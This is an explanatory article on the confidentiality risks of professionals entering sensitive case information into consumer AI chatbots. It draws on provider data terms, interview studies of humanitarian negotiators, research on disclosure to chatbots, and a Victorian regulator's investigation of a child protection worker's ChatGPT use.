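# Confidentiality risks when professionals put sensitive case information into consumer AI chatbots

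## What happens to text typed into a consumer chatbot

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer requests typed in ordinary language. People use them at work to tidy reports, translate letters and prepare for difficult meetings. Some of these people, such as social workers, negotiators in armed conflicts, government officials and people preparing a legal case, hold information about others that they are supposed to keep confidential. When one of them pastes such information into a personal chatbot account, the company that runs the chatbot gets a copy. The confidentiality risk depends on who may read that copy, how long the company keeps it and where it can go next.

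Case information is what a professional knows about a particular person, dispute or operation through their work, including identities, plans and locations. A very short text can contain all three, as in this invented request from a family support worker: "Write a calm checklist for Dana R. She leaves her husband on Friday after school pick-up and takes both boys to the refuge on Mill Lane." The street name alone would mean little to most readers, but with all the details together, the husband would know when and where to wait.

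How a chatbot company handles a request depends first on the kind of account. A consumer account is a personal account, free or paid, under the company's standard terms for individuals. An employer buys an organisational account under a contract that sets how the company stores and uses data. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), for example, classes the paid Pro and Max plans as consumer accounts, along with the free plan, and places Team and Enterprise under commercial terms.

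### The path of a prompt

When the support worker sends the request from a consumer account, the browser transmits the text to the chatbot company's servers, where the model computes a reply. Anthropic encrypts Claude conversations in transit and in storage, which helps against someone tapping the line or stealing a disk. The company's own systems still have access to the text, because the model can only process readable text. Disclosure, meaning that case information reaches the chatbot company, therefore happens as soon as the worker sends the request, and nothing later in the process reverses it.

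Along with the text, OpenAI collects the user's IP address, the date and time, the type of device and the general area the device connects from, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). It also already holds the account owner's name and contact details. In the invented case, these details link the note to a named worker and, roughly, to a town.

The company then stores the exchange in the chat history. ChatGPT keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, whether or not they archive it (OpenAI, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*). Gemini automatically deletes chats after 18 months by default, but the user can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never (Google, *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). A worker who never deletes chats may leave years of case information in their ChatGPT history.

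Software also checks conversations for misuse. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its services to prevent fraud, illegal activity and abuse. Anthropic's automated systems flag chats that appear to break its usage rules. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. Professionals who write about violence, trafficking or child abuse for legitimate reasons could plausibly trigger these checks more often than people who write about everyday topics, though Anthropic gives no figures on this.

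People may also read the text. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs every access and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed or used. By default, Anthropic's employees cannot open a consumer conversation unless the user shares it as feedback or a designated safety team needs it to enforce the usage rules. Google routinely sends a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, who judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful.

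Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them. This protects the support worker but does much less for Dana R., whose name is in the text. The word "de-identified" in these terms has the same limitation. De-identification properly means removing or changing names and other details so that a text no longer points to a particular person, but OpenAI promises data that no longer identify "you", meaning the account holder.

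All three companies may also use consumer chats to train their models, which means adjusting them using large amounts of text, depending on the user's settings. Training is hard to undo. If a Claude user turns this use off, Anthropic stops using old and new chats for future training, but the data remain in training runs already under way and in models already finished. A model trained on a chat may or may not be able to reproduce passages from it later, which researchers call memorisation.

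When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the screen immediately, but OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves up to 30 days to remove it from their systems. OpenAI keeps some chats longer for security or legal reasons, and the 30-day limit does not apply to chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Google can keep a chat for up to three years if human reviewers have seen it, even after the user deletes it.

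If the support worker sends the request on 1 December 2026 and deletes it that evening, OpenAI's normal deadline for removing it from ChatGPT is 31 December. Anthropic's deadline for Claude is the same, but if the safety system has flagged the chat, Anthropic could keep it until December 2028. Google could keep a Gemini chat until December 2029 if it had already been picked for human review.

### Uploaded files and memory

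Professionals often upload a whole document instead of typing a summary, and the file can remain after they delete the conversation. ChatGPT can save it to a separate area called the Library, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy. Some users also have a "Recently deleted" folder, from which they can restore a file until it is permanently deleted. Files added to a project stay until someone deletes the file or the project, and colleagues can share projects. Files uploaded as background knowledge for a custom version of ChatGPT stay until the owner deletes that version. To remove a case file, a worker therefore has to know where it was saved.

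Google uses image-recognition software to read the text in a photo or screenshot and then handles it like any other prompt. If the Keep Activity setting is on, Google can use an uploaded photo of a handwritten case note to improve its products, and human reviewers may see it.

Memory lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations to personalise later ones, so a detail from one case can surface while the worker is working on another. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats in this way, and its remedy is to delete the chat concerned. ChatGPT users can delete stored memories as well as conversations. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* allows limited use of earlier conversations for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory and personalisation are off.

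### Disclosure and exposure

The steps described so far take place inside the chatbot company or at contractors who handle chats on its instructions. Every prompt containing case information discloses that information to the company. Exposure, which people usually fear more, occurs when the information reaches someone outside the company and its contractors, such as a court, an intruder or the public. As far as anyone can tell, most disclosures never lead to exposure. News reports often treat the two as the same, which makes some incidents sound worse than they were and leaves everyday disclosures unnoticed. Chatbot companies add to the confusion by using "disclose" in their policies to mean passing data to outsiders.

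Under the three companies' ordinary terms, other parties can receive users' conversations in several ways, although none of the companies sells them. Users can publish a chat through a shared link or connect outside services, which receive parts of the chat and handle them under their own policies. A merger or bankruptcy can also transfer the data to another firm.

Authorities can also obtain chats from the provider. OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a search warrant or equivalent before the company gives the content of chats to US law enforcement, except in emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI tells the user beforehand unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. The notice goes to the account holder, so Dana R. would hear of it only if the support worker passed it on. Authorities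 can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, which can be longer than the normal deletion period.

That policy covers only government requests, not requests from private parties in lawsuits or disclosures OpenAI makes on its own initiative. OpenAI's privacy policy is broader. It lets the company share personal data with authorities or other third parties if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law, or in order to protect people's safety. Anthropic's policy of 8 July 2026, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, is similarly broad. It permits sharing where Anthropic believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to comply with the law, prevent serious harm, address fraud or enforce its terms. Users may well assume stronger protection. *Engagement-Optimized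 Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 adults living in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support, found expectations of privacy that the law did not match.

### The terms in late 2026

Organisational accounts have different defaults. OpenAI (2026) does not train on business customers' data unless they agree, and on some plans the customer decides how long chats are kept. Otherwise, chats stay until someone deletes them, according to OpenAI's guidance for business users, and the owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a limit of 90 days or more. Deleted chats take up to 30 days to be removed, according to ConductAtlas' *Data Deletion Timeline*. In a separate summary of OpenAI's business terms, ConductAtlas reports that only authorised staff may open customer conversations, and only for specified purposes.

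Google sells Workspace accounts to businesses, schools and public bodies, and promises that nobody will review their content or use it to train models outside the customer's organisation without permission (Google, 2026). Anthropic's pricing page, as quoted by the website AI Productivity, sets the same default on training for Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. However, in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the retention periods for deleted and flagged chats are the same as those for consumers.

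A provider can narrow a data-retention exemption after agreeing to it. Some organisations had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, but since 9 June 2026 they must accept 30 days of storage if they want to use its most capable models, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Anthropic logs every time a person accesses that data, and reviewers cannot alter the log.

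The table compares the main terms. "Undated" marks a page without a fixed date.

| Account | Training by default | Retention | After deletion | Human review | Release to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Yes, unless the user opts out. OpenAI, 10 Sept 2026 | Until the user deletes. OpenAI, undated | Up to 30 days; longer for security or legal reasons, or if already de-identified. OpenAI, undated | Four permitted reasons. OpenAI, undated | US requests for content: warrant or equivalent, except in emergencies. OpenAI, 1 Jan 2026 |
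| OpenAI, organisational | No. OpenAI, 8 Jan 2026 | Until deleted; Enterprise can set 90 days or more. OpenAI, undated | Up to 30 days, subject to law. ConductAtlas, undated | Listed purposes only. ConductAtlas, undated | Same policy on government requests. OpenAI, 1 Jan 2026 |
| Anthropic, consumer | Yes, unless the user opts out. ConductAtlas, policy of 8 July 2026 | As long as "reasonably necessary"; up to 5 years de-identified if training is on. Anthropic, undated | Up to 30 days; flagged chats up to 2 years. Anthropic, undated | Only for feedback or enforcement of usage rules. Anthropic, undated | Good-faith belief that law, safety, fraud or its terms require it. ConductAtlas, policy of 8 July 2026 |
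| Anthropic, organisational | No. AI Productivity, undated | Saved chats stay until deleted. Anthropic, undated | Up to 30 days; flagged chats up to 2 years. Anthropic, undated | Only with consent or for a safety review. AI Productivity, undated | Depends on the customer's agreement. ConductAtlas, policy of 8 July 2026 |
| Google, consumer | Yes, while Keep Activity is on. Google, 10 Aug 2026 | 18 months unless changed. Google, 29 June 2026 | Human-reviewed chats up to 3 years. Google, 29 June 2026 | A subset of chats. Google, 10 Aug 2026 | To meet legal process or enforceable requests (wording for EU and UK users). Google, 10 Aug 2026 |
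| Google, organisational | No, without permission. Google, 6 Oct 2026 | Gemini app: 18 months unless administrators choose 3 or 36. Google, 6 Oct 2026 | Depends on the data processing contract. Google, 6 Oct 2026 | No, without permission. Google, 6 Oct 2026 | Depends on the data processing contract. Google, 6 Oct 2026 |

Consumer and organisational accounts differ most on training. They differ less on storage than the marketing suggests. An organisational account can also give the employer access to what staff enter, which a consumer account normally does not. OpenAI, for example, lets administrators of a business account see its members' content. A child protection agency may want this access so that it can find out what its staff have entered.

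Anthropic's consumer policy allows it to train models on users' chats unless they opt out. Anthropic asked existing users to choose in a pop-up window, and after 8 October 2025 they had to answer to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

### Temporary chats and training opt-outs

A temporary chat, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat, stays out of the visible history but only partly protects confidentiality. In ChatGPT, it creates no memories and OpenAI does not train on it, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, the same limit that normally applies to an ordinary chat after deletion. If the user saves the conversation, it becomes an ordinary chat and the usual settings apply again. If a custom version of ChatGPT sends data to an outside service, that service may keep the data for longer than 30 days and use them for its own purposes. On eligible Enterprise accounts,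 the employer can retrieve temporary chats for 30 days.

Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours and does not train on them, though human reviewers may still see them for safety purposes. When a user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files, and may keep the reviewed material for three years. A support worker who sends feedback about a poorly written checklist could therefore also send Google the details of every case they entered that day.

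A training opt-out is a setting that stops the company from using conversations to train later models, but not from storing them. In ChatGPT, it removes only one of OpenAI's four reasons for letting people read chats. In Claude, it also avoids the five-year training copy, which reduces how long data are kept. Under the policy of 8 July 2026, however, Anthropic still uses conversations for model improvement if its systems flag them for safety review or the user reports them. Google controls both training and storage through one setting, Keep Activity. Switching it off ends training on future chats and cuts their storage to 72 hours, except when the user submits feedback.

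Both settings are worth using, but they only limit what the company does with Dana R.'s address after receiving it.

### The duty of confidentiality

For many professionals, the chatbot provider's receipt of the text is already a problem. Social workers, lawyers, doctors and many officials owe a duty of confidentiality. They may pass on what they learn through their work only with the person's consent, under a legal power, or to others who have a proper role in the case. The wording varies by profession and country, but in general, passing information on outside these limits is a breach even if nobody is harmed. A doctor who posts a patient's file to the wrong address has a confidentiality problem even if the envelope comes back unopened.

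Disclosing confidential information to a chatbot company is not always a breach. Professionals already entrust such information to technology companies through their email and case management systems. The difference lies in the terms on which the company receives it. With an organisational account, the employer has chosen the supplier and agreed terms. Google, for example, undertakes to process Workspace customers' data only on their instructions. With a consumer account, the employer has no agreement with the company, which may use the text for its own purposes, such as improving its products.

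The companies leave this problem to the user. Anthropic's consumer policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, makes people responsible for having "the necessary rights, permissions, or authority" to provide whatever they enter. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Accepting a chatbot's terms does not give a support worker the authority to share Dana R.'s plans outside the agency. Entering those plans may breach the worker's duty to Dana R. even if the worker deletes the chat within a minute, nobody at the company ever opens it, and the husband gets no closer to finding the refuge.

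## Humanitarian negotiators who grew comfortable with ChatGPT

Humanitarian negotiators also handle confidential information, and some use ChatGPT to prepare for talks. They bargain with governments, militias and local leaders so that food, medicine and aid workers can reach people in conflict zones, which the profession calls frontline negotiation. Two papers from 2024, both led by researchers at Harvard University, report interviews with such negotiators about their use of AI. One interviewee, whom both papers call P4, was wary of ChatGPT at first but later pasted in transcripts of discussions. If many professionals do the same, employers cannot rely on their staff's initial caution to last.

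### What a leaked note could do

Frontline negotiators usually bargain from the weaker position. *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes unarmed aid workers negotiating with armed groups, or with local governments backed by soldiers, and appealing to humanitarian principles that may mean little to the other side. One negotiator interviewed for the paper had lost 22 colleagues to violence over a career of several decades.

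To prepare, negotiators condense interviews, meeting notes and old documents into standard templates. One template, the Island of Agreement, separates the facts and norms that both sides accept from those they dispute. The facts can include how many people need aid, where they are and how ill or hungry they are. The Iceberg template sets out the other side's demands and the reasoning and values behind them. A stakeholder map shows who could help or block a deal. Negotiators also work out a bottom line, the point at which they would walk away, and a red line, a concession that would be too dangerous or would break a core principle.

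A few lines of a negotiator's notes could do a lot of harm, as in this invented example: "The commander's brother-in-law says he will let us through if the clinic gets fuel. Ask for 30 trucks, settle for 12. Leyla's team takes the river road on Tuesday." If the commander reads it, he knows that his brother-in-law has been talking, and he has no reason to allow more than 12 trucks. If one of his rivals reads it, Leyla's team is in danger because the rival knows which road they will take and when.

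A leak could also end the talks without anyone being hurt. One negotiator told Ma, Mei and colleagues about drinking tea with a counterpart for weeks before the other side trusted them enough to discuss anything of substance. The counterpart might lose that trust after discovering that private conversations had reached outsiders, and without it the aid may not get through. In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) also warn that leaked information could endanger negotiators and others involved. Neither paper reports that this has happened through a chatbot.

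### Two papers with overlapping interviews

*Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* began as a test of whether ChatGPT could do negotiators' paperwork. The researchers set up three custom versions to fill in the templates and tried them on two anonymised real cases. When they submitted the same prompt 30 times, the answers barely varied, and the summaries of one case closely resembled those that experienced negotiators had written. ChatGPT took seconds to fill in a template that typically takes negotiators hours or days, but they have to give it the case material to save that time.

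The researchers then sent a survey to networks of negotiators that included staff of the United Nations, the World Food Programme and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Of the 35 people who replied, 13 gave interviews of about an hour. They described how they prepare, watched a video of ChatGPT filling in an Iceberg template and discussed where such a tool might help or cause trouble.

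Confidentiality worried the negotiators. One participant, P5, wanted them to disguise cases for the chatbot as they already do in training, for instance by calling a country "A". Confidentiality agreements also stop aid organisations from learning from each other's past negotiations, and another participant, P10, hoped that AI could one day remove enough context for them to share cases. Ma and colleagues concluded that negotiators had grown more comfortable with ChatGPT but still did not understand its privacy policies well enough.

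The second paper, *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, reports on 14 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, held after 30 people answered a survey. One of its authors is a veteran negotiator, who took no part in collecting or analysing the data to avoid biasing the results. The researchers also ran a practical test with a new group, whose size the paper gives as 15 in one place and 18 in another. Each person shared their screen and had up to 20 minutes to use ChatGPT to plan a negotiation from an anonymised real case file. They then planned a different case in an interface the researchers had built.

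Ten of the participants pasted the entire case file into ChatGPT. The researchers had supplied the file and asked them to use the tool, so this was not careless, but it suggests how people work when nobody has taught them another way. One participant noticed that ChatGPT never pointed out what was missing from a document, so a user who leaves something out risks a worse answer. A negotiator who handles real files in the same way will upload names and places that the task does not need.

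The later paper almost certainly reuses interviews from the earlier one, though readers could easily take the two for separate confirmations of the same pattern. Their interview counts differ, but many of the same remarks appear in both, often word for word and under the same participant numbers. P4's story is in both papers, so its repetition adds no new evidence.

### P4's account

P4 started using ChatGPT while handling high-security matters in an unnamed country. At first, P4 worried about breaches and put nothing about security into it. P4 said the worry eased because of "ease of use, and seeing how useful it was". By the time of the interview, P4 felt much more comfortable pasting in transcripts and asking for summaries, and doubted they would have done so at the beginning.

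P4 still withheld high-security matters, security protocols and confidential documents, and would not upload the transcript of a high-stakes discussion that was meant to stay secret. The later paper shortens the quotation and omits the limit on transcripts and the mention of the country, which makes P4 sound less careful than in the original.

P4 kept the most dangerous material off limits throughout, but came to accept uploading ordinary transcripts, a moderately sensitive kind of material that P4 had previously ruled out. That change could still expose sensitive details. A security protocol is easy to recognise from its title, but a transcript can run for an hour and mention in passing where a driver lives. P4 would have to reread each transcript before uploading it to keep such details out, and people ask for summaries largely to avoid that reading.

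Ma and colleagues drew different conclusions from the same story in their two papers. In the first, they treat it as a sign that negotiators are likely to accept these tools as they get to know them, provided that the tools address their main concerns. In the second, they call the same change complacency and warn that it could lead negotiators to share sensitive information unintentionally. P4's words fit either interpretation because they describe growing comfort without showing whether it was justified.

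Both papers also write that negotiators in general grew more comfortable or less cautious, but P4 is the only person they quote to support this. Another negotiator mentioned giving ChatGPT a transcript and asking which questions they had failed to ask, but the papers do not report whether that person had once been warier. Other interviewees may have said similar things that the researchers left out. However, the interview guide in the first paper covers preparation, tasks that AI might take over and situations in which the person would rather not rely on it, with no question about how anyone's habits had changed. An interviewee who had become more careful, or who had never changed, might not have thought to mention it.

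P4 was also speaking from memory, and nobody counted the uploads or compared early prompts with later ones. The papers do not specify whether P4 used a consumer or an organisational account, or whether the transcripts contained real names. Every upload disclosed something to the chatbot company, but nothing in the papers suggests that any of it reached anyone outside the company.

### Evidence from companion and support chatbots

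Researchers have more often studied people who turn to chatbots for comfort or company, and several interview studies describe a change like P4's. In *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support. None had started for that reason; some had wanted help with programming, and others were curious. João, a 28-year-old in Brazil, described gradually becoming more comfortable sharing personal information and compared this to how people learn to trust each other. Some participants told the chatbot more than they had intended.

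Chiu and Foote (2026) heard similar accounts from 15 users of companion chatbots such as Replika, designed to act as a friend or partner. Many began with everyday matters and shared more as the chatbot came to seem more human. They too kept some things back. Several withheld their full names or photographs, two said they withheld government identifiers such as social security numbers, and four used false names.

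Larger studies support part of the pattern. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 300 people's ChatGPT histories, which contained 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. Over that period, disclosure of personal data became more common and covered more kinds of information. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, people volunteered more information as time went on and felt closer to the chatbot.

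In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those whose early use was more intensive disclosed more at the follow-up. Among otherwise similar people, a one-standard-deviation difference in early intensity went with a 0.28-standard-deviation difference in later disclosure. This compares heavy users with light ones, so it does not show that the average person shared more over time. The result would hold even if everyone had become more guarded, as long as heavy users remained the more open group.

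Other evidence points against a steady loss of caution. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), another study of people's ChatGPT histories, found personal information in about a third of messages. On average, 52.2% of each person's messages containing such information fell in the first half of their history, whereas fading caution should have put clearly more in the second half. However, this measure counts messages without accounting for their sensitivity, so it would show no change if someone moved from mentioning a home town to describing a diagnosis.

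The two sets of histories need not conflict, because people may just be using chatbots more. If someone goes from sending 10 messages a month to 100 over two years, and a third always contain something personal, the number of personal messages rises tenfold even though the person is no less cautious. Karnam and colleagues also found that people brought more kinds of problems to ChatGPT, with marked growth in health and mental health. People who ask about more parts of their lives will reveal more kinds of information. Similarly, a negotiator who uses ChatGPT for every meeting discloses far more than one who tries it twice a year, even if both follow the same rules.

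Disclosure fell in two small experiments. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes one of them, by Croes and Antheunis (2021). People had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks and reported disclosing less as the weeks went by. The experiment predated ChatGPT, and people may have disclosed less partly because the chatbot was duller.

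The other experiment used a more modern chatbot. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) gave 26 students daily therapy exercises for two weeks. Twelve typed to a chatbot, and 14 used a small robot that spoke its replies. In the chatbot group, the share of responses that revealed intimate opinions, judgements or emotions fell from 20% on the first day to 12% on the last. In the robot group, it rose from 27% to 42%. The researchers measured disclosure of personal facts separately and found no significant change over time in either group. This result is more relevant to professionals because the harm from a leaked case note comes from the facts in it, although a test with 26 students could easily miss a modest change.

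These studies show that disclosure often deepens but does not have to. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research similarly, saying that many people disclose sensitive concerns only once they trust a chatbot, but that some never grow closer to it. They also simulated conversations in which a user reveals a mental health crisis after 30 sessions. Because they assumed that enough trust would have built up by then, their results are not further evidence that it does.

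The studies are an imperfect guide to professionals, mainly because most of the secrets in them belong to the person typing. Someone who tells Replika about their own depression has every right to risk their own privacy, but P4 was handling what other people had said. Professional training may make negotiators more careful than the average user, but a mistake would mainly harm someone else, such as the commander's brother-in-law. The precautions that companion users take also do little for third parties. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees had discussed what was going on in the lives of family and friends, and a user's false name does not hide the people they discuss.

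Emotional closeness also has less influence on what people share with a work tool. One companion user told Chiu and Foote that they shared less with ChatGPT because they saw it as a "very intelligent box" rather than someone with an identity. P4 did not mention affection when describing the change. The companion studies make P4's story more believable as one person's experience, but an aid organisation cannot use them to estimate how many of its negotiators have changed in the same way.

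### Why comfort might grow

P4's explanation is that the chatbot was useful, and other research makes this plausible. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026), which appears to draw on the same experiment with students, reports that people in the chatbot group learned over time that giving more detail brought richer and more relevant replies. A negotiator would quickly learn the same, since "Advise me on talks with an armed group" produces generic advice, while a full transcript produces comments on what the commander said. On this account, P4 may have been just as worried about leaks as before but decided that the benefit was worth the risk.

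P4 may also have grown comfortable because nothing bad seemed to happen. P4 had wondered at the start whether there would be breaches, and neither paper mentions any that P4 noticed. People commonly relax about a risk after taking it many times without harm, which would explain why comfort grew with time as well as with the quality of the answers. But P4 did not give this as a reason, and none of these studies tests it directly.

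A more social kind of trust could also play a part. João compared his growing openness to trust between people, and participants in *Tailored to you* felt closer to the chatbot over the same sessions in which they told it more. They also came to see it as more competent and useful. The study includes no causal claims, so any of these feelings could have led to the disclosure. P4 compared AI to an "aspiring partner", but was talking about having one's ideas challenged, which is different from confiding in a friend.

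The most favourable explanation is that P4 had learned enough to justify relaxing, as a person might after reading the terms, turning off training, moving to an organisational account and working out which documents are harmless. P4 still refused to upload security protocols, which suggests they were sorting material by risk. But P4 mentioned only the tool's usefulness, and good summaries don't show who can read the text. Other negotiators told Ma and colleagues that they did not understand enough about privacy or the proper use of sensitive information.

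Workers elsewhere also seem to know little about how ChatGPT stores and processes data. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) tested this knowledge in a survey of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work, and found it low overall. The respondents answered when ChatGPT's Enterprise plan was only five months old, and knowledge may have improved since.

Comparing experienced users with beginners can also mislead, because the survey found that people with stronger privacy concerns used ChatGPT less often and for fewer kinds of task. A group of heavy users will therefore include fewer worried people, even if none of them has changed their mind. P4's account avoids this problem because it follows one person over time. A study that followed a few hundred professionals in the same way, collecting dated prompts and regularly testing what they knew about storage, could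 start to separate the explanations. If people were learning, their knowledge should improve before their sharing increases, and they should share more only where the terms are better. If usefulness were the cause, sharing should increase most on tasks where detail most improves the answer.

My own reading would put usefulness first, since it is the reason that P4 actually gave.

### What 200 quiet uploads show

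More experienced negotiators told Ma and colleagues that they worried less about ChatGPT's factual mistakes because they check its claims with colleagues and contacts on the ground. Someone is likely to notice a wrong date, but a leak produces no such feedback. The quality of a summary doesn't reveal whether a stranger later reads the transcript, and if the other side hardens its position the next month, the negotiator may never find out why.

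Having noticed no exposures is weak evidence that uploading transcripts is safe, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose that each upload has a 0.1% chance of leading to exposure, independent of the others, and that the negotiator has a 10% chance of noticing any exposure. Both figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. A negotiator who uploads four transcripts a week reaches 200 uploads in just under a year.

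The chance that a single upload stays safe is 0.999. The chance that all 200 do is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 0.819, so the chance of at least one exposure is about 18%. For each upload, there is a 0.1% chance of a leak and a 10% chance that the negotiator finds out if it leaks, so the chance of noticing an exposure is 0.01%. The chance of noticing nothing in 200 uploads is 0.9999 to the power of 200, or about 98%.

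Among 1,000 negotiators with the same habits, the outcome would look roughly like this:

| After 200 uploads each | Negotiators |
|---|---|
| Had an exposure and noticed it | 20 |
| Had an exposure and noticed nothing | 161 |
| Had no exposure | 819 |

About 980 of the 1,000 negotiators could honestly report using ChatGPT all year without a problem, but 161 of them, about 16%, would have had an exposure without knowing it. The chance that a given negotiator had suffered an exposure was 18% before considering their record, so a year without any sign of trouble lowers it by less than two percentage points.

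Suppose a negotiator starts out thinking it equally likely that the tool never exposes anything or that it carries the 0.1% risk. By the same arithmetic, 200 uploads with no noticed exposure should raise their confidence that the tool is safe from 50% to 50.5%. If they were sure to notice every exposure, it should rise to 55%, which is still not much to rely on when an informant's life is at stake. With a tool ten times as risky, about 87% of negotiators would have had an exposure within the 200 uploads, but 82% of all negotiators would still have noticed nothing.

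Real leaks would not fit this model neatly. The uploads are not independent, because an intruder who gets into an account could take a year of transcripts at once. The number of stored transcripts would then mainly affect how much the intruder takes, and have less effect on whether a break-in happens. Some harm could also come long after the upload, especially if the chat is still in the account. Both problems make a year without known harm even less informative.

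P4 could not have learned from a year of good summaries whether uploading transcripts to ChatGPT was safe. That evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the provider's terms, its security record or an employer that had examined both. This does not show that ChatGPT is dangerous for negotiators. The chance of exposure per upload could be one in a million, in which case P4's transcripts were very probably safe.

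### What employers told negotiators

P8, another interviewee, worked for an organisation that had already restricted the use of AI. Its guidance was "still very vague and very broad", and P8 expected more rules to follow. Vague rules leave the hard decisions to individuals. Almost any negotiator would guess that a security protocol should stay out of ChatGPT, but P4's difficulty was with transcripts, and a negotiator told to "take care with sensitive information" still has to decide whether a meeting transcript counts. A rule that named transcripts would have settled the question, and it would have applied equally in P4's first month and twelfth.

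The organisation's permission may not be enough either. Negotiators act within limits set by those they represent, who can include governments. P10 doubted governments would be happy to learn that AI was involved in negotiating for them. Local people who pass on information also have an interest in where it goes, and one negotiator objected to using AI before anyone had found out how local communities see it.

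Clearer rules might help. In the European survey, Nirschl and colleagues found that people whose employers had a policy on generative AI knew more about how ChatGPT handles data and used it for a wider range of tasks. But they surveyed people only once, and employers that write policies may have had better-informed staff to begin with. They also found no sign that different types of policy affected people's use of ChatGPT differently.

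Ma and colleagues want negotiators and technologists to write professional guidelines together, and the earlier paper also suggests using models that an organisation could run on its own computers. P8 spoke no later than 2024 and expected the rules to change, so the interview is a poor guide to what aid organisations required in 2025 and 2026. But it shows that some negotiators were already using ChatGPT in their work while at least one employer was still deciding what to tell them.

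## The child protection worker in Victoria

A child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a court report about a young child whose parents faced charges related to sexual offences. About a month later, in October 2023, the department that runs child protection in the state told its staff not to enter client or case information into public AI tools. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), which regulates privacy for the state's public bodies, published its findings on the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

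OVIC concluded that the worker had entered names and other personal details, disclosing them to OpenAI. It also concluded that the department had broken the state's privacy rules by doing too little to prevent this. Neither the department nor OVIC could see what the worker had typed, so part of the case is based on inference.

### A report for the Children's Court

When the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing believes a child is not safe at home, it can ask the Children's Court for a protection order. A child protection worker supports the request with a Protection Application Report. The report covers the family's details, strengths and use of services, the events that led to the application, the child's current situation and the worker's assessment of the risks. The court relies on it to decide whether the child needs protection and, if so, which order to make. The orders range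 from one that requires someone to give the court an undertaking to one that places the child in long-term care.

The charges against the parents did not concern offences against the child. Within days of learning of the charges, the department investigated, judged the risk to the child unacceptable and obtained interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. The court still had to decide the child's long-term care arrangements, so the worker wrote the Protection Application Report in about September 2023. A team manager reviewed and signed it before it went to the court.

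According to OVIC, the worker gave ChatGPT names, information about risk assessments and other personal and sensitive information about the child, the mother, the father and a carer. OVIC could not reconstruct the prompts.

### How the use came to light

About a week after the department submitted the report, one of its lawyers read it on the day of another hearing. The lawyer thought the language was odd and the risk assessment inadequate, and suspected that the report had been written with ChatGPT. When staff looked more closely, they found American spellings, nonsensical sentences and a serious contradiction. The report described the father using the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later cited the same doll as one of the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' care.

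That passage made the child's situation look safer than it was. This was a separate harm that could have occurred even if the worker had entered no identifying information. The passage did not change the decisions of the court or the department. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. It notified OVIC in December 2023.

The lawyer checking the court report found the privacy breach only because the writing was poor. If ChatGPT had produced a sound report in the department's usual style, OpenAI would still have received the information, and quite possibly nobody would have noticed. The manager who signed the report had already missed the problem.

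### What the worker said and what OVIC could prove

The worker admitted using ChatGPT for this report and on other occasions, for case notes, letters to clients and two court reports. They told the department that it saved time and made their work look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into full paragraphs. They denied entering personal information and said they removed names and identifying details first, then checked and edited the output.

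Colleagues gave a different account, telling the department that the worker had shown them how to use ChatGPT and had typed in clients' names while doing so. The worker claimed to have used it regularly for about a month before the incident, but colleagues said the team had known about it for three or four months, possibly longer. Neither account shows whether the worker was more cautious at first, as the negotiator P4 was.

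The department's logs showed that someone had opened the ChatGPT website, but not what they entered or what ChatGPT replied. The worker's ChatGPT account would normally have kept a history of both, but OVIC does not say that anyone obtained it. The worker resigned, which limited how far the department could question them.

OVIC therefore decided the point on the balance of probabilities, asking which account was more likely to be true. It noted that names and other personal details appeared often in the sections that looked like ChatGPT's work. It also doubted that someone trying to save time would have removed every identifying detail and then put them all back. The worker did not seem to have been careful in general, having left the passage about the doll in the report. The colleagues' account of the demonstrations also suggested that the worker had entered identifying details.

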